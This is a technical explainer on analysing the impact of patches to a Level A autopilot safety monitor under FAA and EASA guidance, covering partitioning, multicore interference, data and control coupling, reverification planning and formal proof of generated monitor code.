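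In data flow analysis, the engineers trace the information that passes between components. The filter gives the monitor a new input, and a sensor stuck at a high reading could cause the monitor to register constant turbulence. The longer delay can also cause problems in unchanged software. For example, if the software that alerts the pilots was designed on the assumption that any unsafe command will produce a disconnection within 0.3 seconds, that assumption is now wrong.

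Control flow analysis covers the order in which components run and how one can start, stop or delay another. If the monitor has to wait for the filter before it gives a result, a stuck filter will prevent the disconnection. The FAA's best-practice circular treats data coupling and control coupling separately, and an applicant has to analyse both.

Input/output analysis covers the load on data buses, memory access and hardware interfaces. A filter that requests the acceleration 600 times a second might delay other messages on a shared bus.

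The engineers also look for changes in the development environment and process. A new compiler can translate the same source code into different machine instructions. If the manufacturer builds the monitor and the autopilot together, a new compiler changes the autopilot's executable code as well, and the patch is no longer confined to the monitor.

The longer delay needs the most attention in the operational characteristics analysis, which covers changes to gains, filters, limits, data validation, interrupt and exception handling, and fault mitigation. The engineers have to decide whether the extra elevator travel is tolerable. For the filter, they have to determine what happens if the autopilot runs away during turbulence, when the filter makes the monitor wait longer before reacting.

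The next analysis concerns certification maintenance requirements, which are mandatory checks during service, usually for failures that the crew would not notice. A dead monitor is such a failure because it behaves like a monitor with nothing to report. Suppose the monitor's hardware fails silently once in 100 million hours and a self-test finds the failure within 100 hours. The probability that the monitor is dead when a runaway occurs is then about 5 × 10⁻⁷. If the patch disables the self-test and leaves only a check every 1,000 hours, the probability rises to 5 × 10⁻⁶. That would use up the entire miss probability in the earlier illustration, before counting any software errors.

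Finally, partitioning analysis checks that the patch leaves the protective mechanisms intact. For example, an engineer might move the boundary between the monitor's memory and the autopilot's to give the monitor another 480 bytes. That change would require separate evidence that the boundary still works.

The FAA noted that the ten analyses were not exhaustive, and security is an obvious addition. EASA has included cybersecurity in its certification specifications since January 2021. The Aerospace Industries Association (AIA), an American trade body, reviewed the industry's security standard, DO-326A, and found that its impact analysis did not fit the usual method. The AIA's *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity Change Impact Assessment and Affected areas* (2022) explains that engineers normally identify the direct changes and then the unchanged areas that those changes may affect. Under DO-326A,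 they instead decided what to submit based on the severity of the threats to the whole product, which is hard to establish for an older aircraft that never had a security assessment. The AIA wanted security analysis to follow the usual method and passed the work to the committees responsible for the standard. Security would become a question for the monitor if the manufacturer also let airlines load the patch over a wireless link.

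### Warning signs

Chapter 11 also gave examples of changes that could harm safety. Four of them had numbers:

| What the engineers measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Spare memory | Less than 5% |
| Spare processor time | Less than 10%, or unpredictable |
| Spare input/output capacity | Less than 5% |
| Coverage analysis of data and control coupling | More than 50% to be redone |

The coverage analysis checks whether the tests have exercised the dependencies between components. If the monitor and neighbouring components have 20 such dependencies and a patch affects 11 of them, the engineers have to redo 55% of the analysis.

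By these figures, the stored commands and the filter both deserve a closer look, because the commands leave only 1.5% of memory free and the filter leaves 7% of processor time. A monitor with 6% of its memory free is hardly safer than one with 4%, however, and the FAA offered the percentages only as examples, without explaining where they came from.

The simplest version of the patch shows why the percentages are not enough. If the delay is a single number compared with a counter that is large enough, the patch passes all four tests because it needs no extra memory or time, adds no traffic and barely changes the coupling. But it lets a runaway elevator travel two degrees further, and the FAA's examples of possible harm to safety also included any reduction in safety margins.

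The FAA named safety monitors, partitioning and redundancy among the parts of the software where a significant change could harm safety. It was also wary of changes to any code that performs a safety-related function, which it defined as one that could cause a major, hazardous or catastrophic failure condition or let it go undetected. Any monitor worth installing would perform such a function.

In chapter 10, which dealt with older systems, the FAA ruled out counting lines of code to decide whether a change is minor and required the decision to be based on the impact analysis. This seems right for monitors in particular, because much of their behaviour depends on a few thresholds.

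### Whether the list still applies

The list dates from the period of DO-178B. The FAA issued Order 8110.49 in June 2003, and chapter 11 kept its 2003 text through the last amendment in April 2017. An earlier FAA notice, *Guidelines for the Oversight of Software Change Impact Analyses* (2000), covered the same subject. *A systematic process for changing safety-critical software* (Rierson, 2000) set out activities to consider when making such changes. Rierson worked for the FAA and wrote mainly about aviation, but thought the ideas would also suit medical and nuclear systems.

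The FAA withdrew the chapter on 29 March 2018, when its *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), Order 8110.49A, replaced the old order and dropped chapters 5 to 16. The FAA said it wanted to eliminate duplication or conflict, and that either AC 20-115D and AC 00-69 now covered the topics or it had removed them. It did not say which applied to each chapter.

The old order conflicted with AC 20-115D on at least one point. It did not automatically accept DO-178A Level 2 software as equivalent to Level B, whereas AC 20-115D does. AC 20-115D still requires an impact analysis, and AC 00-69 lists eight items, but neither repeats the full set of ten analyses or gives the percentages.

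An applicant therefore has no obligation to follow chapter 11, and an FAA engineer cannot cite 5% of spare memory as current policy. The chapter is still a good checklist, and for a monitor it is in some respects more useful than its successor, the eight-item list in AC 00-69. That list does not mention maintenance requirements or partitioning by name, and an engineer using it could easily forget that a failed monitor gives no sign that it has failed. The list does name configuration data, which matters if the 0.3 seconds is stored in a parameter data item. An engineer would do well to use both lists.

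Even without chapter 11, an applicant still has to show which software the patch affects. They probably cannot do that without a timing analysis, because the monitor's purpose is to act in time.

### How engineers do the analysis in practice

The broadest evidence comes from *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice* (de la Vara, Borg and colleagues, 2016), which covered how people analysed the effects of changes on safety evidence, including requirements, tests and safety analyses. The survey received 97 usable responses from 28 countries and 16 industries. Aerospace was the most common industry and DO-178 the most common standard.

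Much of the work was manual. The table shows the share of respondents who had no automated help, not even a search tool, when each kind of item changed.

| Item that changed | Fully manual analysis |
|---|---|
| Source code | 31.5% |
| Test case specifications | 39.2% |
| Requirements specifications | 40.0% |
| Safety analysis results | 40.8% |
| Safety cases | 56.1% |
| Assumptions and operating conditions | 68.1% |

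(A safety case is a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.)

Engineers had the most help with source code and the least with assumptions, which are harder to trace when someone patches a monitor. A search for the constant will find every place where the program uses the 0.3 seconds, but it will miss a sentence in the safety assessment that assumes the elevator can travel no more than 3 degrees past its limit.

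Half of the respondents found tool support insufficient in most or all of their projects. About 72% struggled to determine how a change affected system safety in at least some projects, and 69% lacked the traceability to know its consequences. More experienced people reported these difficulties only slightly less often, and greater automation made little difference. Of those who answered a question about how to improve the situation, 67% suggested improvements related to information, such as traceability, guidance or training, and 36% mentioned tools.

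De la Vara and colleagues were also concerned that about 29% of respondents said changes had never affected a safety case, or had done so in only a few projects. That could be harmless if the engineers wrote the safety case after making the changes, or if the changes did not matter to the argument. But it could also mean that people were changing systems without updating the safety argument.

The survey has limitations. The respondents were volunteers, many recruited through LinkedIn groups. They answered in late 2013 and early 2014, so the tools may have improved since. They also reported what they found difficult, not how often they missed something.

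A smaller study gives a better idea of the daily work. For *Practitioners’ Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software*, Borg, de la Vara and Wnuk (2016) interviewed 14 engineers in Sweden and India at a company that makes industrial control systems. Before submitting a change to the software, which had more than a million lines of code, a developer had to complete a form with 12 questions, including which documents to modify and which tests to run.

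On average, the engineers did about one impact analysis a week and spent one or two hours on it, or 50 to 100 hours a year. One estimated that an average analysis took five minutes, while three estimated a day or two. The estimates differ partly because engineers learn much of what they need while investigating the problem, and it is hard to say where the investigation ends and the impact analysis begins. Some engineers may also save time by copying and pasting. One developer said that even a quick analysis takes an hour or two "if you fill it in honestly, without copy-paste".

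None of the engineers named the source code as a major difficulty. They had more trouble deciding which requirements a change affected, which documents to update and which tests to repeat. A senior developer said that the tests a change affects indirectly "are quite difficult". In the autopilot example, the change directly affects the test of the 0.3-second delay, which is easy to find. People tend to miss indirectly affected tests, such as a test of the pilots' alert that another team wrote assuming the old delay.

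Another engineer had no way to tell whether his answers were right, and said, "I am the judge." A junior developer suggested that colleagues review each impact analysis before its author submits it, as they already did with code. This seems a sensible precaution for a Level A monitor, particularly if the reviewer comes from the system safety team.

Borg and colleagues also tried to measure the quality of an analysis by counting how often engineers had revised their reports, reasoning that a difficult analysis would need more corrections. Some of the engineers agreed, but others said they had mostly been correcting typing errors. We therefore cannot tell from the study how many effects the engineers overlooked. Because it covers one company outside aviation, the hours it reports are also only a rough guide to how long a monitor patch would take.

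Both studies suggest that the engineers who first develop a monitor can do a lot to make later patches safer. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* says that recognising the impact of a change takes "a significant amount of detective work" if nobody has recorded the assumptions and context behind a safety claim. Suppose the original engineers wrote down that they chose 0.3 seconds because the pilots could recover from 3 degrees of extra elevator travel but had never been tested with more. Anyone proposing 0.5 seconds would see the problem at once. If the engineers recorded only the number, the next engineer would have to work out why they chose it, and might reasonably conclude that it was arbitrary.

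## Showing that the change stays inside the monitor

Engineers call a patch confined if the impact analysis finds that it affects only the monitor. For that to be true:

- All other software, including its data, must be identical to the approved baseline.
- The patched monitor must be unable to corrupt other software's memory or take its processor time.
- Every message the monitor sends must still suit the software that receives it, in both content and timing.
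- The computer, its operating system and their settings must be the same as before.

It is much easier to show that a change stays inside the monitor if the components are isolated from one another. Andersson, Chaki and de Niz (2019), in *Use of Virtual Machines in Avionics Systems and Assurance Concerns*, explain that under DO-178C, engineers can verify one component without recertifying all of them only if the components are isolated. They studied virtual machines, which let several programs share a computer as if each had it to itself. They warn that this isolation "is not absolute", because the components still exchange data and share hardware.

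### Partitioning in memory and in time

Partitioning is the usual way to isolate software on a shared computer. Section 2.4.1 of DO-178C asks for the following:

- A component cannot contaminate another partition's code, data or input/output.
- It uses a shared processor only during its scheduled time.
- If hardware that only one component uses fails, the failure does not harm the others.
- Software that enforces the partitioning has at least the highest software level of the components it separates.
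- The system safety assessment covers any hardware that enforces the partitioning.

An operating system that separates a Level A monitor from a Level C autopilot must therefore be Level A itself. DO-178B left some readers unsure whether it allowed breaches of partitioning. DO-178C removed the confusion, according to the FAA's comparison of the two editions.

Many partitioned systems follow ARINC 653, a standard for the interface between avionics applications and their operating system. Each partition has a fixed area of memory and fixed windows of processor time. Engineers set both in configuration tables before flight, and the applications cannot alter them.

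The operating system protects memory with the processor's memory management unit, a circuit that checks every address a program tries to use. If a bug makes the monitor try to write to the autopilot's memory, the circuit blocks the write and signals the operating system, which can restart the monitor's partition or shut it down.

The operating system protects processor time by repeating a fixed schedule. The monitor in the example runs 600 times a second, so the schedule could last 1.67 milliseconds, with 1 millisecond for the monitor, 0.6 for the autopilot and the rest for switching between them. According to Rapita Systems, which sells software testing tools, a timer interrupts the running application at the end of its window and starts the operating system, which saves the application's state and determines which partition runs next.

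Suppose a patch adds a turbulence filter and the monitor now needs 1.05 milliseconds. The operating system enforces the partitioning by stopping the monitor after 1 millisecond, so the autopilot starts on time, but the monitor has not finished its check. The engineers could extend the monitor's window to 1.1 milliseconds, but that would leave the autopilot with less than 0.57 milliseconds. The patch would no longer be confined to the monitor, and the engineers would have to show again that the autopilot can finish in time.

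Even with correct windows, one partition can delay another slightly. If the monitor's window ends during an operating system call that the timer cannot interrupt, the autopilot starts late. Rapita Systems warns about this variation, called jitter, when it has no established upper limit. The monitor also leaves data in the cache, a small, fast memory, so the autopilot runs more slowly until it has reloaded what it needs. Engineers have to find the worst case for both effects and allow enough time for them in the autopilot's window.

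### Changing one application on a shared computer

On older aircraft, each function typically had its own box. An FAA handbook describes software integration in those systems as "rather simplistic", because engineers mostly compiled the program and loaded it. In integrated modular avionics, several functions share one computer, known as the platform, and different companies may supply the applications.

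RTCA's guidance for these systems is DO-297, published in 2005. The FAA's draft circular AC 20-170A, *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)*, and EASA's *AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* (2018) accept it with some additions. Applicants have to show that functions on the shared computer are as well isolated as they would be in separate boxes.

DO-297 divides the work into six tasks: accepting the platform, accepting each application, accepting the integrated system, installing it in the aircraft, changing parts of it and reusing them elsewhere. Because of this division, a manufacturer that patches the monitor repeats only the necessary work on the monitor and its integration with the rest of the system, while the platform and the unaffected applications keep their acceptance.

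This depends on a property that DO-297 calls composability, which means that integrating a new application does not invalidate any verified requirement of the applications already there. To take credit for it after a patch, the applicant would need to:

- show that the platform's partitioning works, and that the patch has not impaired it, the allocation of resources or the platform's health monitoring;
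- keep the monitor within the platform's usage domain, an exhaustive list of conditions such as limits on memory or message traffic;
- define the evidence for each objective for which it wants credit, and record its acceptance in a formal review;
- analyse the change at the level of resource allocation, the platform and the applications, with an agreement between the companies involved on how to report changes to each other.

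However, both authorities make an exception for applications that are functionally coupled. A monitor and its autopilot are coupled by design, so partitioning is not enough to keep the autopilot's acceptance. Partitioning is a much stronger argument for keeping the acceptance of an unrelated application on the same computer, such as one that controls cabin pressure.

A shared computer can also undermine the monitor's independence, because one platform fault could disable several functions, a risk the FAA lists among its concerns. A manufacturer can avoid this by giving the monitor its own computer. It is then also easier to show that a patch is confined, because the monitor no longer shares memory or processor time with the autopilot.

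The FAA and EASA differ on what a supplier can obtain in advance. The FAA's *Integrated Modular Avionics Development, Verification, Integration, and Approval Using RTCA/DO-297* (2013) has a chapter on acceptance letters for individual components, but the draft that would replace it does not. EASA does not issue these letters, and credit it grants for one aircraft does not carry over to another product. In Europe, only an authorisation under a technical standard order gives formal credit. Applicants can still reuse their old evidence, but they have to demonstrate compliance again.

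### How a patch can reach other software

The table lists the main ways a monitor patch can affect other software and the evidence an engineer could use to rule out each one.

| Route | Possible effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | A bug writes outside the monitor's area | Tests in which the platform blocks forbidden writes, and an unchanged memory map |
| Processor time | The monitor overruns or delays the next partition | Worst-case execution time within the existing window, and a limit on switching delays |
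| Shared inputs | The monitor's extra requests delay or remove data that others need | Bus load analysis, and tests that other readers still receive the same data |
| Output messages | A message changes its meaning, rate or timing | Interface review, and tests with each component that receives it |
| Other processor cores | The monitor's memory traffic slows software on another core | Interference analysis, and tests on the actual processor |
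| Shared libraries | A corrected routine also changes the autopilot | Separate copies of the library, with the autopilot's copy unchanged |
| Compiler | A rebuild changes the autopilot's machine instructions | Byte-for-byte comparison with the approved executable |
| Configuration data | A new table changes another application's memory, time or messages | Comparison of the old and new tables, and verification of every difference |

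The monitor can affect other software even if it only reads shared inputs, because some interfaces delete a message once a program has read it. If the turbulence filter reads the vertical acceleration before the autopilot does, the autopilot may not receive it.

A correct fix to a shared library can still change how software outside the monitor behaves. Suppose the monitor's engineers correct a rounding error in a routine that the autopilot also uses. If they rebuild both programs, the autopilot's commands change by a fraction of a degree. The new commands may be better, but nobody has tested the autopilot with the changed routine.

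The simplest protection is to leave the autopilot's executable alone. If the installed file matches the approved one byte for byte, neither a new compiler nor a library built into the file can have changed it. The engineers also have to compare any library that the autopilot loads from a separate file when it starts.

Configuration tables need particular care because the operating system uses them to enforce the partitioning. A tool often generates these tables, and the FAA's draft gives the example of a tool that produces an erroneous table which later tests do not easily detect. If nothing else would detect such an error, the applicant has to qualify the tool, which means showing that it is dependable enough for the job. A tool whose output becomes part of a Level A system must be qualified at the most demanding of the five levels.

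### Interference between processor cores

A multicore processor runs several programs at the same time, so giving each program its own time window is no longer enough to isolate it. The cores share memory and the connections to it, so when two cores need the same memory at once, one has to wait.

Suppose the monitor and the autopilot run on different cores, and the autopilot has 0.6 milliseconds to finish. It takes 0.5 milliseconds when the other core is idle and 0.57 milliseconds when the old monitor is running there. The patched monitor uses memory more heavily, so the autopilot now takes 0.61 milliseconds. It misses its deadline even though nobody has changed it and the patch may not have changed any data that passes between the two programs.

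The FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (AC 20-193, 2024) calls such a path an interference channel. The circular applies if at least two cores are active and any of the software, or the hardware containing the processor, is Level A, B or C. Two cores running in lock-step are exempt, as are cores that communicate only over conventional avionics data buses. EASA's counterpart is *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022).

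For a processor with a Level A monitor, the applicant has to identify the interference channels and verify the means of controlling them. Engineers might limit each core's memory traffic, divide the cache between cores, or schedule the monitor and the autopilot so that they never run at the same time. The applicant also has to show that the total demand does not exceed the processor's resources in the worst case.

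How much testing the patch then requires depends on the platform. Robust time partitioning on a multicore processor means each partition stays within its allotted execution time whether the other cores are idle or all busy. If the applicant has verified this and the equivalent protection for memory and other resources, engineers can test the monitor and measure its worst-case execution time separately from the other partitions.

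Without robust partitioning, the engineers can do this only for software that is protected from the interference they identified. They have to test anything else on the actual processor with all the software running in its final configuration. A simulation is a poor substitute because it may not reproduce the processor's internal mechanisms accurately. If the autopilot needs this combined testing, its old timing results are also doubtful, because the engineers measured them with the old monitor running.

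The FAA's guidance does not cover operating systems that move programs freely between cores during operation, or simultaneous multithreading, in which one core runs several streams of instructions at once. The FAA considers that industry and the authorities have too little experience with multithreading to support guidance on it. A manufacturer that wants to use either feature has to explain how the processor's behaviour will remain predictable.

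Andersson and colleagues warned in 2019 that delays from shared multicore hardware break existing isolation techniques. They also found a lack of verified hypervisors, the programs that keep virtual machines apart. AC 20-193 provides a way to assess the delays for a given processor, but the applicant still has to find every channel that causes them. If another channel turns up late in the project, the applicant has to deal with it the same way.

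### Data and control coupling in two components

Two components have data coupling if one depends on data from the other. They have control coupling if one influences whether, when or in what order the other runs. Applicants have to confirm that their tests have exercised both kinds.

DO-178B gave no measurable criterion for when this coverage was sufficient, so the FAA commissioned research from Boeing that led to a handbook. Engineers first list the dependencies between components, including their order, timing and data. They then choose a review, analysis or test for each dependency, and justify any that no test covers. For data, the tests must exercise every pair of places where one sets a value and the other uses it.

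For example, a second component alerts the pilots based on a status value set by the monitor. The monitor sets this value to 0 while the autopilot is engaged and to 1 after disconnecting it. The alert component runs immediately after the monitor and warns of a disconnection if the value is anything other than 0. If an unsafe command has lasted 0.35 seconds and the value is still 0, the alert component reports that the monitor has failed.

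The table compares two patches. One raises the delay to 0.5 seconds. The other adds a turbulence filter and a new status value, 2, which means the monitor is waiting to determine whether turbulence is the cause.

| Dependency | Longer delay | Turbulence filter |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Values 0 and 1 keep their meaning | The alert component mistakes 2 for a disconnection |
| Order | The monitor still runs before the alert component | The filter must also finish before the monitor |
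| Timing | The alert component reports a failed monitor after 0.35 seconds | The wait may be longer, but the status is 2, so there is no failure report |

With the longer delay, the pilots would see a false report of a failed monitor for 0.15 seconds before every genuine disconnection. With the filter, they would hear the disconnection alert while the autopilot was still flying the aeroplane. In both cases the alert component's code matches the approved version and the monitor stays within its allotted memory and processing time, but a message that the monitor is supposed to send carries the wrong information.

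A test of the monitor alone would miss both problems. To catch the longer delay, the engineers have to run the two components together with an unsafe command lasting at least 0.5 seconds. To catch the filter problem, they need a test in which the monitor sets the status to 2 and the alert component reads it. According to the FAA's best practices, coupling analysis relies on good design, such as specifying the interfaces between components.

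### Changing the delay as data

If the delay sits in a parameter data item, the engineers may be able to verify the new data file separately from the code. Section 6.6 of DO-178C allows this only if all of these conditions hold:

- Tests have shown that the code correctly handles every file that complies with the defined structure and attributes, such as the permitted range of each value.
- The code is robust if a file does not comply.
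- It is possible to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents.
- The life-cycle data allow engineers to manage the file as a separate item.

Suppose the original requirements allowed any delay from 0.1 to 1 second, and the engineers tested the code across that range. They also checked that the monitor rejects a missing value, a corrupt file or a delay of 5 seconds. Someone can then change the delay from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds and verify only the new file, by checking that its structure and every value in it are correct.

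If the original range ended at 0.4 seconds, the engineers would also have to verify the code again, because a longer delay could expose a fault that the original tests missed. In the impact analysis example, the counter could only reach 255, which is 0.425 seconds at 600 runs a second. Tests at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 seconds would all have passed, but with a delay of 0.5 seconds the monitor would never disconnect the autopilot. The FAA expects developers to have a process for recognising when a data change means modifying the code or verifying it again.

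Storing the delay as data does not reduce the rigour required. EASA and the FAA's draft both assign a parameter data item the same software level as the component that uses it, so the file with the monitor's delay is Level A. The people responsible for the system requirement still have to accept the longer delay.

### What partitioning cannot confine

DO-297 defines partitioning as a way to ensure that "only intended coupling occurs". Partitioning prevents the monitor from overwriting the autopilot's memory or using its processor time. The monitor's command to disconnect the autopilot is intended coupling, so partitioning should not block it. If a patch changes when the monitor sends that command, the aircraft behaves differently even though every other program is the same.

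For example, suppose engineers add a trip condition so that the monitor also disconnects the autopilot if the elevator command reverses direction more than five times in a second, which could be a sign of a dangerous oscillation. They can reasonably call the patch confined if they rule out every route in the earlier table by showing that the patched monitor fits its memory and processor window, its messages have the same format and timing, and the autopilot's executable is identical.

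On a gusty approach, a healthy autopilot may reverse the elevator six times in a second. The old monitor would have left the autopilot engaged, but the new one disconnects it, and the pilots have to take over at 200 feet. The tests of the autopilot's control laws are still valid, because it computes the same commands from the same inputs. But a test that the aircraft can complete an automatic landing in gusts may now fail.

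The new condition can also expose weaknesses in unchanged software. If the autopilot used to disconnect once a year across the fleet and now disconnects every week, the code that re-engages it runs about 50 times as often, and an old fault in that code is more likely to appear.

The engineers therefore have to assess the new behaviour as well as show that there is no interference. They could replay recorded flights through the old and new monitors and examine every case in which only one of them disconnects the autopilot. Simulator sessions would help show whether pilots can take over safely in those cases. In the system safety assessment, the engineers then have to weigh the runaways the new condition catches against the extra false disconnections it causes.

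## Deciding what must be verified again

After the impact analysis, the engineers divide the software into three groups. Changed software is the part they edited. Affected software is unedited, but the patch may alter its behaviour, inputs, timing or memory. Everything else is unaffected. Changed software needs the most verification, and unaffected software needs the least.

### Changed, affected and unaffected software

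Changed software has to meet every DO-178C objective for its level. For the autopilot's Level A monitor, that means all 71, although some need no new work. The planning objectives, for example, remain satisfied if the team follows the approved plans. The engineers have to review the edited requirements, design and code, and repeat the tests based on those requirements. They also measure structural coverage, which is how thoroughly the tests exercise the code.

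In Order 8110.49, the FAA asked for less work on affected software. Engineers had to test the affected functions against their requirements and cover the data and control coupling with other components, but they might not have to measure coverage inside each component again. For example, if a longer delay affects the component that alerts the pilots, engineers must test the alerts with the patched monitor, but they might not have to check again that the tests reach every branch of the alert code.

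Structural coverage depends on the code and the tests, so it stays the same if neither changes. But a patch can lead engineers to change the tests. Suppose one test of the alert component uses a status value that the patched monitor no longer sends. If the engineers delete that test, the remaining tests may not reach the code that handles the value, and the old coverage result would then be wrong.

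Unaffected software keeps its approval. The FAA also allowed applicants to cite trouble-free service as evidence that it contained few hidden errors.

The FAA wrote these rules in 2003 for manufacturers that wanted to start using DO-178B on legacy software approved under DO-178 or DO-178A. DO-178A called for tests that exercised the logic and computations but set no measure of their thoroughness, so some of this software had no coverage results. The concession on affected software spared manufacturers from producing coverage results for unedited code. A monitor first approved under DO-178C already has these results, and its engineers only have to show that they are still valid.

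The FAA has since withdrawn these rules. An applicant can still propose the same division in its plan, but must persuade the authority that the division suits the patch.

### Conditions for reusing earlier evidence

Another withdrawn chapter of the order covered the reuse of life-cycle data from one certification project in the next. The FAA set these conditions:

- The data are the same as when the authority approved them.
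- The software needs the same level as before, or a lower one.
- The inputs have equivalent ranges and data types.
- The software runs on the same target computer, and its operational use is the same.
- The applicant has carried out equivalent integration and system tests on that computer and system.
- The applicant lists the reused data in the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification and gives its reasons.

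The FAA refused reuse that would harm safety or exceed a pre-approved range of data or parameters. Engineers also had to verify again any requirement they had originally verified only at system level. They could reuse a tool's qualification data only if they used the same version in the same way.

The autopilot's control laws easily meet these conditions after a patch to the monitor's delay. The alert component is harder to assess because it receives the same status values as before, with equivalent ranges and types, but the value for a disconnection arrives 0.2 seconds later. The condition on inputs does not mention timing, so an engineer who treated the list as complete might reuse a timing test that no longer represents the aircraft.

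### Three patches to the same monitor

Patches that look similar can require very different amounts of repeated testing. The following example compares three patches to one Level A monitor. Its figures are invented, and some differ from those in earlier examples.

The monitor disconnects the autopilot after a delay of 0.3 seconds, which is stored in a parameter data item. The monitor has a 5-millisecond slot on the processor and needs at most 4.2 milliseconds. The original engineers verified every delay from 0.1 to 0.4 seconds, testing the code both alone and with the alert component, which reports a failed monitor after 0.45 seconds. In a simulator, pilots also recovered from a runaway that moved the elevator 4 degrees past its limit, and the system requirement allows that much travel.

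The smallest patch raises the delay to 0.4 seconds. The code stays the same and the old tests already cover the new value, so the engineers verify the data file and confirm that the monitor uses it correctly. The FAA listed a similar change, a new gain within a band already tested and approved, as one that might qualify for simpler treatment. But it excluded systems with in-service difficulties, so the airlines' complaints about false disconnections could have ruled out simpler treatment for this patch.

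The next patch raises the delay to 0.5 seconds, as the airlines want. The monitor rejects any data file with a delay above 0.4 seconds, so the engineers have to edit the code that checks the range. The alert component is now affected because it would report a failed monitor 0.05 seconds before each genuine disconnection. The pilots also have to recover from 5 degrees of extra elevator travel, which nobody has tested.

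The last patch keeps the delay at 0.3 seconds but adds an input, the aircraft's vertical acceleration, and a condition that stops the monitor from disconnecting the autopilot in turbulence. The monitor now needs up to 4.6 milliseconds, so its spare time falls from 16% of the slot to 8%, below the 10% that the FAA once treated as a warning sign. It still fits, but another patch of the same size would use up the slot. This patch, too, affects the alert component, which would report a failed monitor whenever turbulence kept the command outside its limit for 0.45 seconds.

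The table shows which tests the engineers might repeat or add for each patch. Its rows roughly follow the levels of testing in the FAA's order.

| Level of testing | Delay of 0.4 seconds | Delay of 0.5 seconds | Turbulence condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | None, but check the data file | Range check and delay, up to and just above 0.5 seconds | New condition and the whole disconnection decision |
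| Software integration | None | Monitor with the alert component | Monitor with the alert component, and with missing or frozen acceleration data |
| Hardware/software integration | Load the file and confirm a disconnection after 0.4 seconds | Disconnection after 0.5 seconds, and worst-case execution time | Worst-case execution time, and delays on the data bus |
| System laboratory | None | Runaway with the real disconnect mechanism | Runaways in simulated calm air and turbulence |
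| Flight simulator | None | Pilots recover from 5 degrees of extra travel | Pilots recover from runaways in turbulence |
| Aircraft on the ground | None, but confirm the part number | Disconnection on the installed system | Acceleration signal reaches the monitor |
| Aircraft in flight | None | Recovery, if the simulator cannot represent it well enough | Healthy autopilot stays engaged in turbulence |

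The 0.4-second patch needs so little testing only because the original engineers verified the whole range at every level. A patch can rely on earlier verification only within the narrowest range covered at any level. If the engineers had tested the code up to 0.4 seconds but tested the pilots with no more than 3 degrees of extra travel, the patch would need new simulator sessions.

Tests on the aircraft also add work for the authority. Before an official ground or flight test, the FAA requires an inspection to show that the installed software is the approved, controlled version and loaded correctly.

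### Structural coverage of the larger decision

The turbulence patch also requires more tests for modified condition/decision coverage, the Level A criterion under which tests must show that each condition independently affects the decision. The original monitor disconnects the autopilot if three conditions are true: the command has been outside its limit for the full delay, the autopilot is engaged, and the aircraft is airborne. The patch adds a fourth condition, that there is no turbulence.

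Engineers need a pair of tests for each condition, with different outcomes and no difference in the other conditions. The pairs can share a test, so a decision with *n* independent conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests. The old decision needed at least four, and the new one needs at least five:

| Test | Outside limit for full delay | Autopilot engaged | Airborne | No turbulence | Expected result |
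|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disconnect |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Stay engaged |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No disconnect command |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No disconnect command |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Stay engaged |

Tests 1 to 4 are the old tests with the acceleration set to represent calm air. The engineers have to run them again because the decision's code has changed. Only test 5 is new, so the extra work is modest even though the number of possible combinations of conditions has risen from eight to 16.

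The monitor can pass all five tests and still be dangerous. The expected result of test 5 is the same whether the autopilot is following a gust or running away in turbulence, so a monitor that passes will never stop a runaway in turbulence. The tests miss this problem because they match a requirement that is itself wrong. The simulator sessions with runaways in turbulence are more likely to expose it.

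### Repeating verification by proof

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, sets out how applicants can use mathematical proofs as evidence. They have to apply it together with DO-178C because the FAA does not accept the supplements on their own. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the ESBMC verification tool, describes proof under DO-333 as a partial substitute for structural testing.

According to *Software is infrastructure* (2025), Airbus has replaced some unit testing with what it calls unit proof, in which engineers prove that the code meets its low-level requirements. It started with programs for the A400M, A380 and A350. Rolls-Royce has used a similar tool to generate test cases.

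Proof is attractive for patches because a computer can repeat much of the work. Most verification tools discard their intermediate results when they finish. *Reusing Precisions for Efficient Regression Verification* (2013) describes reusing some of them to verify the next version of the program, and reports that this made verification significantly faster in experiments on industrial code.

A monitor is a particularly good candidate because engineers can generate its code from a short description. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, describe a tool for monitors written in Copilot, a language used at NASA that has nothing to do with the AI assistants of the same name. An engineer writes the conditions to monitor, and the Copilot compiler generates a program in the language C. The new tool, CopilotVerifier,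 then tries to prove that the C program behaves as the engineer's description specifies:

1. It proves that the description and the C program start with the same stored values.
2. It assumes that their values match at some arbitrary moment, and proves that they still match after one more step.
3. It proves that both trigger the same actions, with the same data, at each step.

Together these cover a run of any length. One example is a thermostat that averages five temperature readings and turns the heating on below 18°C and off above 21°C. The proof for a single step has 44 parts. Thirty show that the program stays within the bounds of its memory arrays, ten show that the stored values match, and four show that the heating commands match. For a more realistic monitor, which warns when a drone is too close to another aircraft, the tool proved the main result in less than a second.

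Scott and colleagues built CopilotVerifier in just under a year. The tool exposed several errors in the Copilot compiler, which the compiler's developers then fixed. In one, the generated code gave the sign of zero as 1 instead of 0.

With a tool like this, an engineer could change the autopilot monitor's delay in the description, generate new code and repeat the proof, perhaps within seconds. But even a small change can make the underlying solver take arbitrarily long, so a one-digit patch does not guarantee a quick proof. The proof also leaves several things open:

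- **The description.** If 0.5 seconds is the wrong delay, the tool will prove that the code correctly uses the wrong delay.
- **The machine code.** CopilotVerifier analyses the program with compiler optimisation turned off. If engineers turn it on for the version that flies, they have to trust the compiler.
- **Decimal arithmetic.** By default, the tool checks that both versions perform the same floating-point operations in the same order. It does not check that the results are accurate.
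- **The response to a trigger.** The proof assumes that the code that carries out an action, such as disconnecting the autopilot, does not corrupt the monitor's memory.
- **Time and memory.** For monitors on experimental NASA drones, engineers used randomised tests and measurement tools to show that both stayed within bounds.

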